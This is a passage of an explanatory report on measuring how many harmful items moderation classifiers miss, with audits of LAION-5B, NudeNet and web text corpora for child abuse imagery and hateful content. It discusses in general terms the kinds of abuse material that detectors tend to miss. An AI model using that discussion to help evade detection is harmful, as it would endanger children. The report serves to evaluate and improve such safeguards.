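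Regulation has not yet made it standard to report recall. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define accuracy. Draft reporting templates asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". To show how accuracy can mislead, Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" in the Act as precision and recall.

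### Sampling by score

Moderators can find more misses with the same effort if they look where misses are most likely. In stratified sampling, a model scores the unflagged items and sorts them into strata of items with similar scores. Moderators label a random sample from each stratum. To estimate the total number of misses, they multiply the harmful share of each sample by the number of items in its stratum, then add up the results.

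Wei and colleagues tested this on the comments their keyword filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, to score the comments and split them into strata of equal size. They labeled a small pilot sample from each stratum to find where the labels were most mixed, then did the remaining labeling there, since a stratum that is almost entirely harmless or almost entirely toxic needs few labels. The best versions needed up to half as many labels as simple random sampling.

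Moderators can also give each item its own chance of selection, an approach called importance sampling. *Low-Shot Validation*, a 2021 paper on measuring classifiers for rare categories, describes how to correct for the unequal chances. An item with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten items, and one with a 1 in 2,000 chance counts as 2,000. Every item must have some chance of selection, or the sample can't represent it.

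With either method, a poor scoring model does not bias the estimated number of misses, because people label the sampled items and the weights correct for how moderators chose them. But a poor model can make the estimate very imprecise. *Low-Shot Validation* notes that neural networks' scores are often badly calibrated, meaning they don't match the true probabilities, and that this is a particular problem for rare categories.

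Recall estimates can be very uncertain when the score is a poor guide to which items are harmful. On the hypothetical platform, moderators put the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged items in one stratum and the other 9.7 million in a second. They check 5,000 from each and find ten harmful items in the first and none in the second. The best estimate is then 200 misses and a recall of 67%. But by the rule of three, the second stratum could hold up to 5,820 harmful items, which would reduce recall to about 6%. If moderators had found one harmful item there, it would have counted as 1,940, and the estimated recall would have been 16%.

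A general classifier's score is therefore a poor way to sort the items. A calm threat may have a toxicity score close to zero, which would put it in the huge second stratum with millions of harmless posts. A specialised detector, or a language model given a precise definition of the harm, is more likely to put it in a small stratum that moderators can check thoroughly. Moderators still have to sample the rest, since this second model will also miss some cases.

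The saving Wei and colleagues measured may also be smaller for severe harms. When toxic comments were rarer, splitting the comments into more strata stopped helping because each stratum had too few labels. In the hypothetical case, at 90% recall, harmful items would be about 9,000 times rarer among unflagged items than toxic comments were in their test.

### Seeding known examples

Moderators can send confirmed examples of the harm through the same system as real content and count how many the classifier flags, which avoids having to search for rare items. If it flags 180 out of 200, its recall on these examples is 90%, or between about 85% and 93% allowing for chance. The margin of error doesn't depend on how rare the harm is on the platform, so a few hundred examples can be enough.

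The result applies to the platform only if the examples resemble the harm that occurs there, which is often doubtful. People usually find examples because a user reported them, an older filter flagged them or they matched a list of known files. The harm that nobody finds may be quite different. Suppose 60% of real cases resemble the examples, and the classifier catches 90% of those but only 20% of the rest. Its true recall is then 62%, and testing it on more examples of the first kind would not reveal this.

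Test examples can also be too easy if the developer trained the classifier on them or on near copies, because the test then partly measures memory. Testers can reduce this problem by using cases that experts confirmed after training ended. For threats or suicidal messages, they can also ask experts to write new examples, although these may be clearer or more dramatic than real ones.

Seeding is a good way to find specific failures. If the classifier flags only 30 of 100 calm threats, it has a serious gap, whatever share of real threats is calm. Testers can also add known examples to the samples that reviewers read, to measure how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers recognise only 80% of them, the 3,000 clean items on the hypothetical platform count as only about 2,400, and the lower limit on recall falls from 3.9% to about 3.2%.

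### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An operator can estimate the number of harmful items in the same way, using two detectors. Suppose experts confirm 300 harmful items among those that detector A flags and 200 among those that detector B flags, with 120 items in both groups. A flagged 120 of B's 200 items, which suggests that A's recall is 60%. If 300 items are 60% of the total, there are 500 harmful items.

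estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (300 × 200) / 120 = 500

Together the detectors found 380 different items (300 + 200 − 120), which is 76% of 500. The operator gets this figure without reviewing any unflagged items.

The method requires the detectors to be independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a harmful item that A found than one A missed. Detectors that rely on the same cue are not independent. Suppose there are 1,000 abuse images, half of them with nudity, and neither detector can find the images without it. A finds 60% of the 500 images with nudity, and B independently finds 40% of them. The counts are again 300, 200 and 120, so the estimate is still 500 images in all, with 76% found, when the detectors have actually found 38%.

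The estimate would be the same if there were 5,000 images without nudity, because images that neither detector can find don't affect the three counts. Collecting more data doesn't help. In this example, chance alone would leave the estimated total uncertain by only about 43 in either direction, which makes it look much more reliable than it is.

Operators may not know whether two tools rely on the same cue. Some CSAM tools are trained on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. François and colleagues say that an engineer comparing products typically can't tell which approach a vendor uses, so someone could unknowingly buy two tools that both rely on nudity detection. Even tools that work differently tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones.

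For these reasons, the share found is best treated as an upper limit unless there is good evidence that A and B are independent. The estimated total can also be too high, for example if A finds mostly videos and B finds mostly still images, so that few items appear in both groups.

User reports can serve as the second detector, since people notice some harms that a classifier misses. They work better for public threats than for grooming, where the child may not realise there is anything to report. A small random sample of unflagged items is a useful check on either pair of detectors. If the sample contains even a few harmful items when the two-detector estimate implies that almost none are left, both detectors are probably missing the same kinds of harmful item.

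### Legal limits on child abuse test data

The laws that stop most developers from training on CSAM also stop them from keeping it as test data. As a result, according to Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from the child safety organisation Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, most organisations have no access to CSAM, and there are no standard datasets for evaluation and no public benchmark for comparing tools that detect harmful prompts and outputs (*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, 2026).

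These limits affect some methods more than others. Most developers can't use seeding because it requires a stored collection of abuse images. Random sampling needs no such collection because a platform can sample content it already hosts, but moderators need training and legal procedures for any abuse they find. Kale and colleagues warn that seeing such material can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Outside researchers can't simply take a copy of the sample to check the labels.

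Some developers depend on partners who are authorised to store and review CSAM to test their models. At Thorn, which builds detection tools, engineers have to wait for feedback from these partners when a model doesn't perform as expected (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Working with partners lets them test on real material, but each round of changes takes longer.

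### Closed evaluation servers

In April 2026, François and colleagues proposed a shared version of this arrangement. A trusted body would keep a test set of verified material on a secure server. This body could be, for example, NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and assesses online abuse imagery. Developers would submit their models to be run on the server and receive only the results. Hospitals and researchers already use similar systems for medical records.

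The server would return separate results by type of content, demographic group and origin, such as photographs and AI-generated images. This would reveal weaknesses that don't show in an average, but it would require a large test set. If a model catches 900 of 1,000 images, its recall is known to within about two percentage points, but if it catches 45 of 50 in one subgroup, its recall there could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

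A closed server would be a form of seeding, with the same weaknesses. Its test set would contain material that someone had already found and verified, which may differ from what circulates undetected on a particular platform. The test set could also overlap with training data, since developers who train on real abuse images get them from material that bodies like NCMEC and the IWF have verified. The server's operator would need to remove copies of training images from the test set and keep adding new material. To measure false alarms, the operator would also need a large collection of legal images, including ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography.

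Publishing the results could help offenders choose material that a tool tends to miss. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several layers of protection instead of relying on secrecy. Kale and colleagues, however, warn that documentation of safeguards can lead offenders to vulnerable AI models. A server could partly avoid this conflict by giving platforms detailed results and publishing only broad ones.

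### Authorised testing in the US and the UK

Recent debate about authorised testing has mostly concerned image generators, not detectors. Developers want to know whether their models can produce CSAM, but asking a model to do so could be a crime. Mithani reported in September 2025 that US federal law gave no protection for such tests, and that NCMEC was the only group with federal authorisation to handle CSAM. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but that exemption can't protect testers from federal prosecution.

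Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has urged Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for testing. One objection is that offenders could pose as safety researchers, and she suggests limiting the protection to a company's employees and contractors. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

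Generating CSAM for any purpose was still illegal in the US in July 2026, according to the WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The release describes how researchers from MIT and Thorn worked around the ban by examining how offenders had modified a model, without making it produce an image. Their method correctly identified every model in their test that someone had adapted to generate CSAM. The method is useful for checking generators but can't measure a detector's recall.

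The Safe Cloud Storage Act, a related American bill that passed the Senate in May 2026 and then went to the House, would limit liability for companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. It would not solve the problem either, because it does not cover testing.

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI model could produce CSAM, or faced serious legal risk if they tried. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create a defence for people they authorise to carry out such tests. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation.

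The section protects a tester only after ministers have made regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the government will authorise only a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It plans to consult experts on conditions that prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Anyone hoping to use the defence would need to check that the regulations are in force and cover their work.

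The "technology testing defence" is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone has made or adapted it for that purpose. The defence would probably cover a test of an image generator together with its built-in safety filter, but it doesn't seem to cover a test of how many abuse images a platform's upload filter catches, because an upload filter doesn't create anything.

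Detectors come under a different British scheme. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom could require a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorist content or child sexual abuse. Ofcom advised the government on accuracy standards for these tools in May 2026, and the government published the standards on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*. The regulatory news service MLex reported in *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* that Ofcom backed accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns. Auditors can examine how a developer arrived at its recall figure, but without an independent test on verified material, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce it.

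## Auditing image datasets for child abuse imagery

Despite these legal limits, researchers have checked some large public image datasets for CSAM. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, whose builders ran their NSFW detector on all 5.85 billion images and used a separate step to remove illegal content. The detector was 96.1% accurate in their own test. In December 2023, 21 months after the release, a Stanford study reported thousands of suspected CSAM entries in the dataset.

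### How LAION's builders filtered the images

LAION-5B, an open dataset for AI research from the non-profit LAION, consists of links and captions, so users must download the pictures from the web. Schuhmann and colleagues took the links from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded roughly 90% of about 50 billion candidates because the caption did not match the picture well enough. This step improved the captions but did not screen for unsafe images.

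Schuhmann and colleagues tried to remove illegal content from their dataset using the CLIP embeddings of the images and captions. In their announcement of the dataset, they write that they did this "to the possible extent", but they give no error rate. LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

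In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, criticised this step. The builders had compared images with a list of words for unwanted content, and some of the words were legal terms that an image model would not be expected to recognise. Thiel thought a child safety organisation could have helped them filter out every known abuse image while they collected the data.

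Schuhmann and colleagues tagged other offensive images instead of removing them. The NSFW detector tagged sexual images, and Q16 tagged other kinds, such as images of violence or degradation. They wanted researchers to be able to study how to clean a dataset, and they let each user decide what to exclude. They recommended the dataset for academic research only.

Tagging images as NSFW protects people only if the dataset's users filter by those tags. Thiel told Hendrix that developers had trained the first Stable Diffusion image generators on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, including images tagged as NSFW. Stability AI, the company behind most versions of Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

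The builders warn users in their paper against relying on the tags to create a "truly safe" subset. In the appendix, however, they say that the tags filter out "almost all the unsafe results" and give confidence that a model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

The 96.1% figure comes from a balanced set of 3,000 hand-labelled images. It measures how well the detector separates unsafe images from safe ones, and neither label indicates whether an image is legal. The error rate may not apply even to ordinary sexual images in the full dataset. If half of the test images were safe and the detector made errors equally often on both halves, its false positive rate would be 3.9%, which would produce about 220 million false alarms in LAION-5B. But the detector flagged only about 175 million images in total, so either most of its test errors were misses or the test images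 were harder to classify than typical web images.

### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

LAION's earlier dataset, LAION-400M, had about 414 million image-text pairs. LAION said that its filter removed only the NSFW images it detected as illegal and that the rest were marked in the metadata. A CLIP-based flag labeled each entry "NSFW", "unsure" or "unlikely". LAION described the flag as conservative, meaning that it accepted more false alarms to miss fewer NSFW images, and said that less than 1% of the images were NSFW.

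*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) compared this flag with the text that came with the images. Of 89,051 entries whose captions contained one of three ordinary words, about 25,200 (28%) had at least one explicit word in the caption or web address. The table combines the results for the three words.

| LAION's flag | Entries with an explicit word | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW | 1,355 | 5.4% |
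| Unsure | 8,878 | 35.2% |
| Unlikely | 14,963 | 59.4% |

The shares don't measure recall, because the word filter was crude. Some of its words have innocent meanings, and Birhane and colleagues also found harmless pictures with obscene captions. But even if half of the 25,200 images were harmless and every NSFW flag was correct, the flag would have caught only about 11% of the sexual images. A user who also excluded everything marked "unsure" might have caught as many as 81%, so the protection depended heavily on how each user treated "unsure" images.

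The audit did not measure how much CSAM the dataset contained. Its figures also do not apply to LAION-5B, for which LAION built a new detector, partly in response to such criticism. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that other researchers also found hate speech in LAION's captions.

### The Stanford study

The Stanford study began after someone outside the university told Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, about suspicious entries in LAION-5B. Thiel told Hendrix that the team first checked a sample with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, and found no matches.

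According to 404 Media, a senior researcher at the AI company Hugging Face had publicly written that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in the dataset and found none. LAION's later count implies about one suspected link in every 2.6 million entries. At that rate, even a random sample of a million images would probably contain none, so it would have been easy to conclude that the dataset was clean.

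Thiel's team kept looking, starting in about September 2023, and concentrated on the entries that seemed most likely to be illegal. These included images that LAION's own detector had scored as unsafe. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four types of method:

- **Perceptual hash matching** with PhotoDNA.
- **Cryptographic hash matching** against a list from NCMEC, the American clearinghouse.
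- **Similarity search**, which looks for images that resemble confirmed ones.
- **A machine learning classifier** from Thorn, the child safety organisation, which can suggest images that are not yet on any list.

The researchers did not view any of the material. They passed suspected entries to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts can lawfully view such images. The analysts could rule out false matches and record cases where they could not tell a person's age. Their review also kept errors from spreading, because a wrongly confirmed image would have misdirected the similarity search.

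The study identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, or 31%, according to 404 Media. LAION also reports 1,008 confirmed entries. Other press figures differ; heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, for example, puts the Stanford total at 1,673. Some of the other 2,218 suspected entries may also have been illegal, because analysts could not always determine a person's age and some links may have stopped working before anyone could check them.

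The report calls its total a "significant undercount", as IT World Canada notes. Lists of known images are incomplete, classifiers make mistakes, and the team could not see the images as they were when LAION collected the links. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. If CSAM was equally common behind those links, the true total would be about 43% higher than the count. Thiel guessed that the true total was two to five times what the team had found, but he had no measurement to support this.

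### What the study showed about the NSFW score

The NSFW score did not separate illegal images from legal ones, which is unsurprising because none of the detector's training classes referred to age. Even if all the suspected CSAM links in LAION's later count were among the 175 million flagged images, they would make up only about one in 78,000, so human reviewers could not have found the illegal images by working through the flags.

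Tagging also left the illegal images in the dataset, and the deletion step had missed them. Nobody knows what share of the illegal material that step caught, because LAION has not published a verified count of what it removed.

The study can't measure the NSFW detector's recall on CSAM. Thiel's team searched mainly among images the detector had already scored highly, so most of the CSAM they found was bound to have high scores. Suppose 2,000 illegal images had high scores. Recall would be 91% if another 200 had low scores and 9% if another 20,000 did, but a search concentrated on high scores could find nearly the same number of images in both cases.

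LAION later compared hashes for the whole dataset with lists of known material and reports that most matches had high NSFW scores. This suggests that the detector reacted to much of the known material. But LAION combined these matches with material that Stanford researchers had found and had partly selected by score. New material, which is not on any hash list, and abuse imagery without nudity could also have very different distributions of scores.

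Even so, Thiel told Hendrix that the detector's scores were "definitely helpful" to his research because they gave the team somewhere to start. A general score can help auditors decide which images to check first with better tools, even when it is far too imprecise to identify CSAM. However, auditors who check only the high-scoring images will learn nothing about the others.

### LAION's reply and the cleaned dataset

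LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content", had applied "rigorous filters" before release, and that its datasets contained only links (LAION, 2023). It invited the Stanford researchers to help improve the filters. LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months.

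Although the dataset was distributed only as links, its users still faced the risk because training a model on it normally meant downloading the images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set had CSAM unless they had taken "extraordinary measures to stop it". The report advised people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have intermediaries clean them, according to Fortune (2023).

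LAION worked with C3P, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) on a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, which it released on 30 August 2024. C3P and the IWF supplied 16.2 million hashes of known files and links, and Thiel supplied a further list from the Stanford study. LAION removed 2,236 matching links. It could compare the lists without opening a link or looking at an image because it had computed hashes of the dataset's images in early 2023 for a different security purpose.

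LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to its partners. It says far fewer of the links probably worked, since child protection organisations try to get known material taken offline. It also says the result refutes claims that LAION-5B contained many thousands of such links.

The count is a reasonable upper limit for exact copies of files on the partners' lists, but not for all the CSAM in LAION-5B. The image hashes were cryptographic, so altered copies of known images would not match, and neither would images that nobody had yet reported. People who downloaded the dataset earlier may also still have images whose links are now dead.

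LAION's figures suggest that the C3P and Stanford searches each missed links the other found. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, Stanford's 1,714 and the IWF's 18. These 2,861 matches cover only 2,236 different links, so at most 625 links were on both C3P's list and Stanford's. At least 504 of C3P's matches were therefore not on Stanford's list, perhaps because the links were dead or the images had lower NSFW scores.

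Applying the two-detector method to these counts gives a rough total of about 3,100 links (1,129 × 1,714 ÷ 625), which is above LAION's upper bound. The estimate is weak because the lists are not independent and some of Stanford's entries were only suspected.

LAION concluded that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" to keep CSAM out of datasets of this size, and recommended that dataset builders get hash lists from expert organisations. Hash matching already finds a great deal of known material elsewhere. For example, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society reports that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports in the first half of 2025 came from matches with known CSAM.

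### Removing all pictures of children

Hash lists can't remove new material, so Thiel suggested more drastic changes to future datasets, such as leaving out all explicit images or all images of children. Leaving out all images of children would require software that finds ordinary pictures of them with very high recall. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) measured how well current tools do this on samples from two public datasets of ordinary images.

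The best method found 93.9% of the images of children in one of the two samples, the highest rate in either. Running the most sensitive method on all 34.3 million images in LAION-Face would have taken too long and cost too much, so the researchers chose a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the images of children. They estimated that it would leave about 519,000 of the roughly 4.1 million images of children in the collection.

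On the other dataset, CC3M, the chosen filter removed 27.2% of all images but left at least 9,800 that showed children. Running the best methods on LAION-5B's English portion, one image at a time, would take between 10 and 476 years. A developer could shorten this by dividing the work among many machines, but would still have to pay for the computation.

These figures measure how well the tools recognise children in ordinary pictures, not their recall for CSAM. They do show that a broad removal rule is hard to rely on as a safeguard, because even a filter that removes more than a quarter of a dataset can leave thousands of the images it is meant to exclude.

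### The NudeNet dataset

C3P found CSAM in NudeNet, a much smaller dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers had used to build nudity detectors. The dataset had been available to download since June 2019. NudeNet is also the name of one of the detectors that UnsafeBench and other studies compare.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced its findings on 22 October 2025, according to *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (Taylor, 2025). Its analysts used image matching and manual review. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that they found nearly 680 images known or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material, or other harmful material showing minors. More than 120 of these images showed identified or known victims.

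This is about one image in a thousand, compared with one suspected link per 2.6 million entries in LAION-5B. The rates aren't directly comparable, because C3P also counted other harmful images of minors and reviewed images by hand. But much of the difference is probably because LAION-5B covers pictures of every kind, while NudeNet's dataset was collected for nudity detection.

C3P searched only for abuse images it already knew about, so its figure is also likely to be an undercount. The table compares what each search could find.

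| Search | Result | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, LAION-5B, 2023 | 3,226 suspected entries, 1,008 confirmed | Known images and some new ones, mainly among images with high NSFW scores |
| LAION and partners, LAION-5B, 2024 | 2,236 links | Exact copies of listed files, and listed links, whether or not they still worked |
| C3P, NudeNet dataset, 2025 | Nearly 680 images | Images that C3P already knew, with manual review |

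C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited or used the NudeNet dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 used the dataset and 29 used the NudeNet classifier or model. A team that adopted the classifier as a safety filter could therefore have unknowingly relied on a model trained on abuse images. If the dataset's builders had labelled those images simply as nudity, the model would have learned to treat them like any other nude picture.

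Outsiders can audit a dataset only if its owner publishes it. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* points out that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how many current image generators still rely on LAION's datasets. Thiel said his study was possible only because LAION had been open about its data, and he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. The lack of a published finding about a closed dataset is therefore not evidence that it contains no child abuse imagery.

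### What an auditor must do

An auditor must find a lawful partner before opening or copying any data. In the US, viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal crime, even by accident, according to 404 Media. Stanford relied on C3P for verification. The IWF works under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. Two researchers at Purdue University have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility.

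People who don't audit a dataset may face consequences even if they meant no harm. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how app developer Mark Russo uploaded a widely used training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google suspended his accounts. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he could not regain access to his accounts for months.

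Auditors must not view suspected material or collect copies of it, even to check whether a tool was right. The partner's trained analysts should do that check. The audit plan should also say what staff will do if they see such an image by accident, including whom they will tell and how they will avoid making more copies.

Auditors must report suspected CSAM promptly to the appropriate body, such as NCMEC in the US or C3P in Canada. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says the researchers reported the links they found to both organisations so that removal could begin. Auditors should also tell the dataset's owner as soon as it is safe to do so, since the owner can stop distribution and warn people who have copies.

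Dataset owners need a working way to receive reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Someone flagged a suspicious LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and one of the dataset's engineers did not respond until March 2023. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection recommends that everyone who distributes datasets or models give users a way to report illegal content. It also wants research ethics boards to ask where a project's data comes from and what the researchers have done to keep CSAM out.

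The published results should give totals and the types of method used, and omit anything that would help a reader find the material. Corrections to a dataset need the same care, because a public list of removed entries could direct people to illegal images. LAION addressed this risk by removing the matched links together with tens of millions of other entries.

Auditors must state what they checked and what they could not check, including which hash lists they used, how recent those lists were, what share of the links still worked, whether a classifier's score determined which images they examined, and whether they looked for new material. If they find nothing, they should report that no image matched the lists used, because the audit cannot show that the dataset contains no CSAM.

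## Auditing captions and text corpora

Each entry in LAION-5B pairs an image with a caption, and image generators normally learn from both. LAION's NSFW detector scores only the image, so a developer who relies on it to clean the dataset is also using image scores to find harmful captions. Figures from a 2023 audit suggest that the detector catches roughly 30% to 45% of hateful captions.

### An audit of 12.8 million captions

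Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, studied LAION-2B-en, the 2.32 billion entries of LAION-5B with English captions. They took 100,000 random entries from each of the dataset's 128 files and scored the captions with pysentimiento, an open-source text model trained to detect misogyny and racism. It returns the probabilities that a text is hateful, that it targets a specific group, and that it is aggressive. They then compared these probabilities with each picture's NSFW score.

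The text and image scores were only weakly related. The correlation with the NSFW score was 0.227 for hateful text, 0.215 for targeted text and 0.076 for aggressive text, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The p-values were very low, but in a sample of millions that shows only that the correlations are not exactly zero.

The next table gives the share of captions that the text model rated above 0.5. An image counts as flagged if its NSFW score is at least 0.5, the threshold LAION recommends.

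| Rating of the caption | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | Less than 0.01% |

Hateful captions were 26 times as common among flagged images, so the NSFW score gives some information about the text. But Birhane and colleagues also found inoffensive pictures with extremely toxic captions, some about sexual violence against women. They recommend filtering text and images together.

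### Deriving recall from the published rates

The 6.25% in the table is a form of precision. Recall also depends on how many images the detector flagged, because 0.24% of a very large unflagged group can outnumber 6.25% of a small flagged one. If the detector flagged a share f of all images, then:

caught = f × 6.25%

missed = (1 − f) × 0.24%

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

The audit's overall rate of hateful captions, 0.344%, gives one estimate of f. The flagged and unflagged groups must average to that rate, so 6.25f + 0.24(1 − f) = 0.344, and f is about 1.7%. LAION's own figures are higher. Its announcement of the dataset (Beaumont, 2022) reports that the detector flagged 2.9% of LAION-2B-en at the same threshold. Schuhmann and colleagues give 3% for LAION-5B as a whole.

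| Source of f | Images flagged | Hateful captions caught | Hateful captions missed | Derived recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit's overall rate | 1.73% | 13,800 | 30,200 | 31% |
| LAION, English part | 2.9% | 23,200 | 29,800 | 44% |
| LAION, whole dataset | 3.0% | 24,000 | 29,800 | 45% |

These recall figures are calculated from published rates rather than measured directly. LAION's 2.9% is the better choice for f because it is a direct count for the right part of the dataset. However, it would imply an overall hateful caption rate of 0.41%, well outside the audit's margin of error around 0.344%.

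The audit also describes the 0.344% inconsistently, in one place as the share of captions rated above 0.5 on any of the three scores and in another as the share rated hateful. If it covers all three scores, the rate for hateful text alone could be lower, which would reduce both the implied f and the 31%. An appendix gives 0.501 as the lowest hateful score among flagged images, but the main results put 91% of those captions at 0.25 or below. The main results are more believable, because if every flagged image had a hateful caption, the overall rate would be at least as high as the share of images flagged, which is several times the reported 0.344%.

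By any of these figures, the image filter misses more than half of the captions that the text model rated hateful. A developer who removed every flagged image from all of LAION-2B-en would still have about 5.4 million such captions.

Correlation is a poor guide to recall. Targeted text correlates slightly less with the NSFW score than hateful text does, but its derived recall is about 73% with 2.9% of images flagged. Aggressive text has by far the lowest correlation, and its recall could be anywhere from 40% to 100% because the published rate for unflagged images rounds to zero. A vendor who reports only a correlation between a general score and a severe harm has not shown how much of the harm the score detects.

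### How far to trust the caption labels

The reference labels in this audit come from another fallible model. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, lists five captions with their scores. A joking plea for a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression. A political headline about spending on illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hate, a score many readers would dispute.

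If the text model wrongly rates one harmless caption in 1,000 as hateful, mistakes account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.24% hateful-caption rate among unflagged images. With 2.9% of images flagged, removing those mistakes would raise estimated recall from 44% to about 57%. Hateful captions that the text model missed could move the true figure in either direction.

Two of the five printed captions are pornographic, and both scored above 0.9 for hate. Pornographic captions usually accompany pornographic pictures, which LAION built the detector to find, so some of the 44% recall probably comes from pornography with degrading captions. Recall is likely to be lower, perhaps much lower, for racist captions under ordinary photographs. The detector was trained only on pictures, so low recall on such captions isn't a fault in it, but it would be a mistake to treat a low NSFW score as evidence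 that the whole entry is safe.

The result may also not hold for other releases. In the older LAION-400M, 0.298% of captions scored above 0.5 on at least one of the three measures, compared with 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset may have drawn on worse parts of the web, and note that LAION had relaxed its rule for how well a caption must match its picture.

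### What word lists leave in web text

Builders of text-only datasets have to filter the words themselves. The oldest method is a blocklist, which removes any page that contains a listed word. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a well-known dataset cleaned this way. It dates from 2020 and consists of text from Common Crawl, the web archive that LAION also used. Birhane and colleagues cite several audits that found harmful content in such datasets, including a 2021 audit by Dodge, Sap and colleagues. They also note that filtering can erase marginalised groups and languages.

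Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured how much harmful content remains in C4 and in a newer dataset, FineWeb. They had GPT-4o label a million pages from each, and a million from Common Crawl itself, using a detailed prompt that separates "toxic" pages, which promote or enable a harm, from "topical" ones, which only discuss it. For instance, a page that encourages self-harm is toxic, and one about suicide prevention is topical. The table shows the share of pages labelled toxic for each harm, and a page can count under more than one.

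| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

C4 and FineWeb both exclude pages with sexual and hateful keywords, according to Mendu and colleagues. The share of toxic sexual pages in C4 is less than a quarter of that in Common Crawl, but the share of pages that promote illegal activities, mostly smuggling and hacking, is almost the same. A list of mainly sexual and abusive words would be expected to miss these pages, since a guide to smuggling can be written without any of those words.

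These shares don't measure the word lists' recall, because C4 and FineWeb also went through quality filters that removed many harmless pages, such as online shops. If a filter removes half the harmless pages and no harmful ones, the harmful share nearly doubles, even though the word list missed no more pages than before. This may partly explain why FineWeb has a larger share of self-harm pages than unfiltered Common Crawl. To measure a list's recall, someone would have to label the same pages before and after applying the list.

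The GPT-4o prompt's labels are also imperfect, with a precision of 87% and a recall of 79% on pages labelled by experts. Up to a third of those pages were toxic, compared with a few per cent of ordinary web pages, so more than 13% of the prompt's flags in the table above may be wrong.

### A toxicity score on whole web pages

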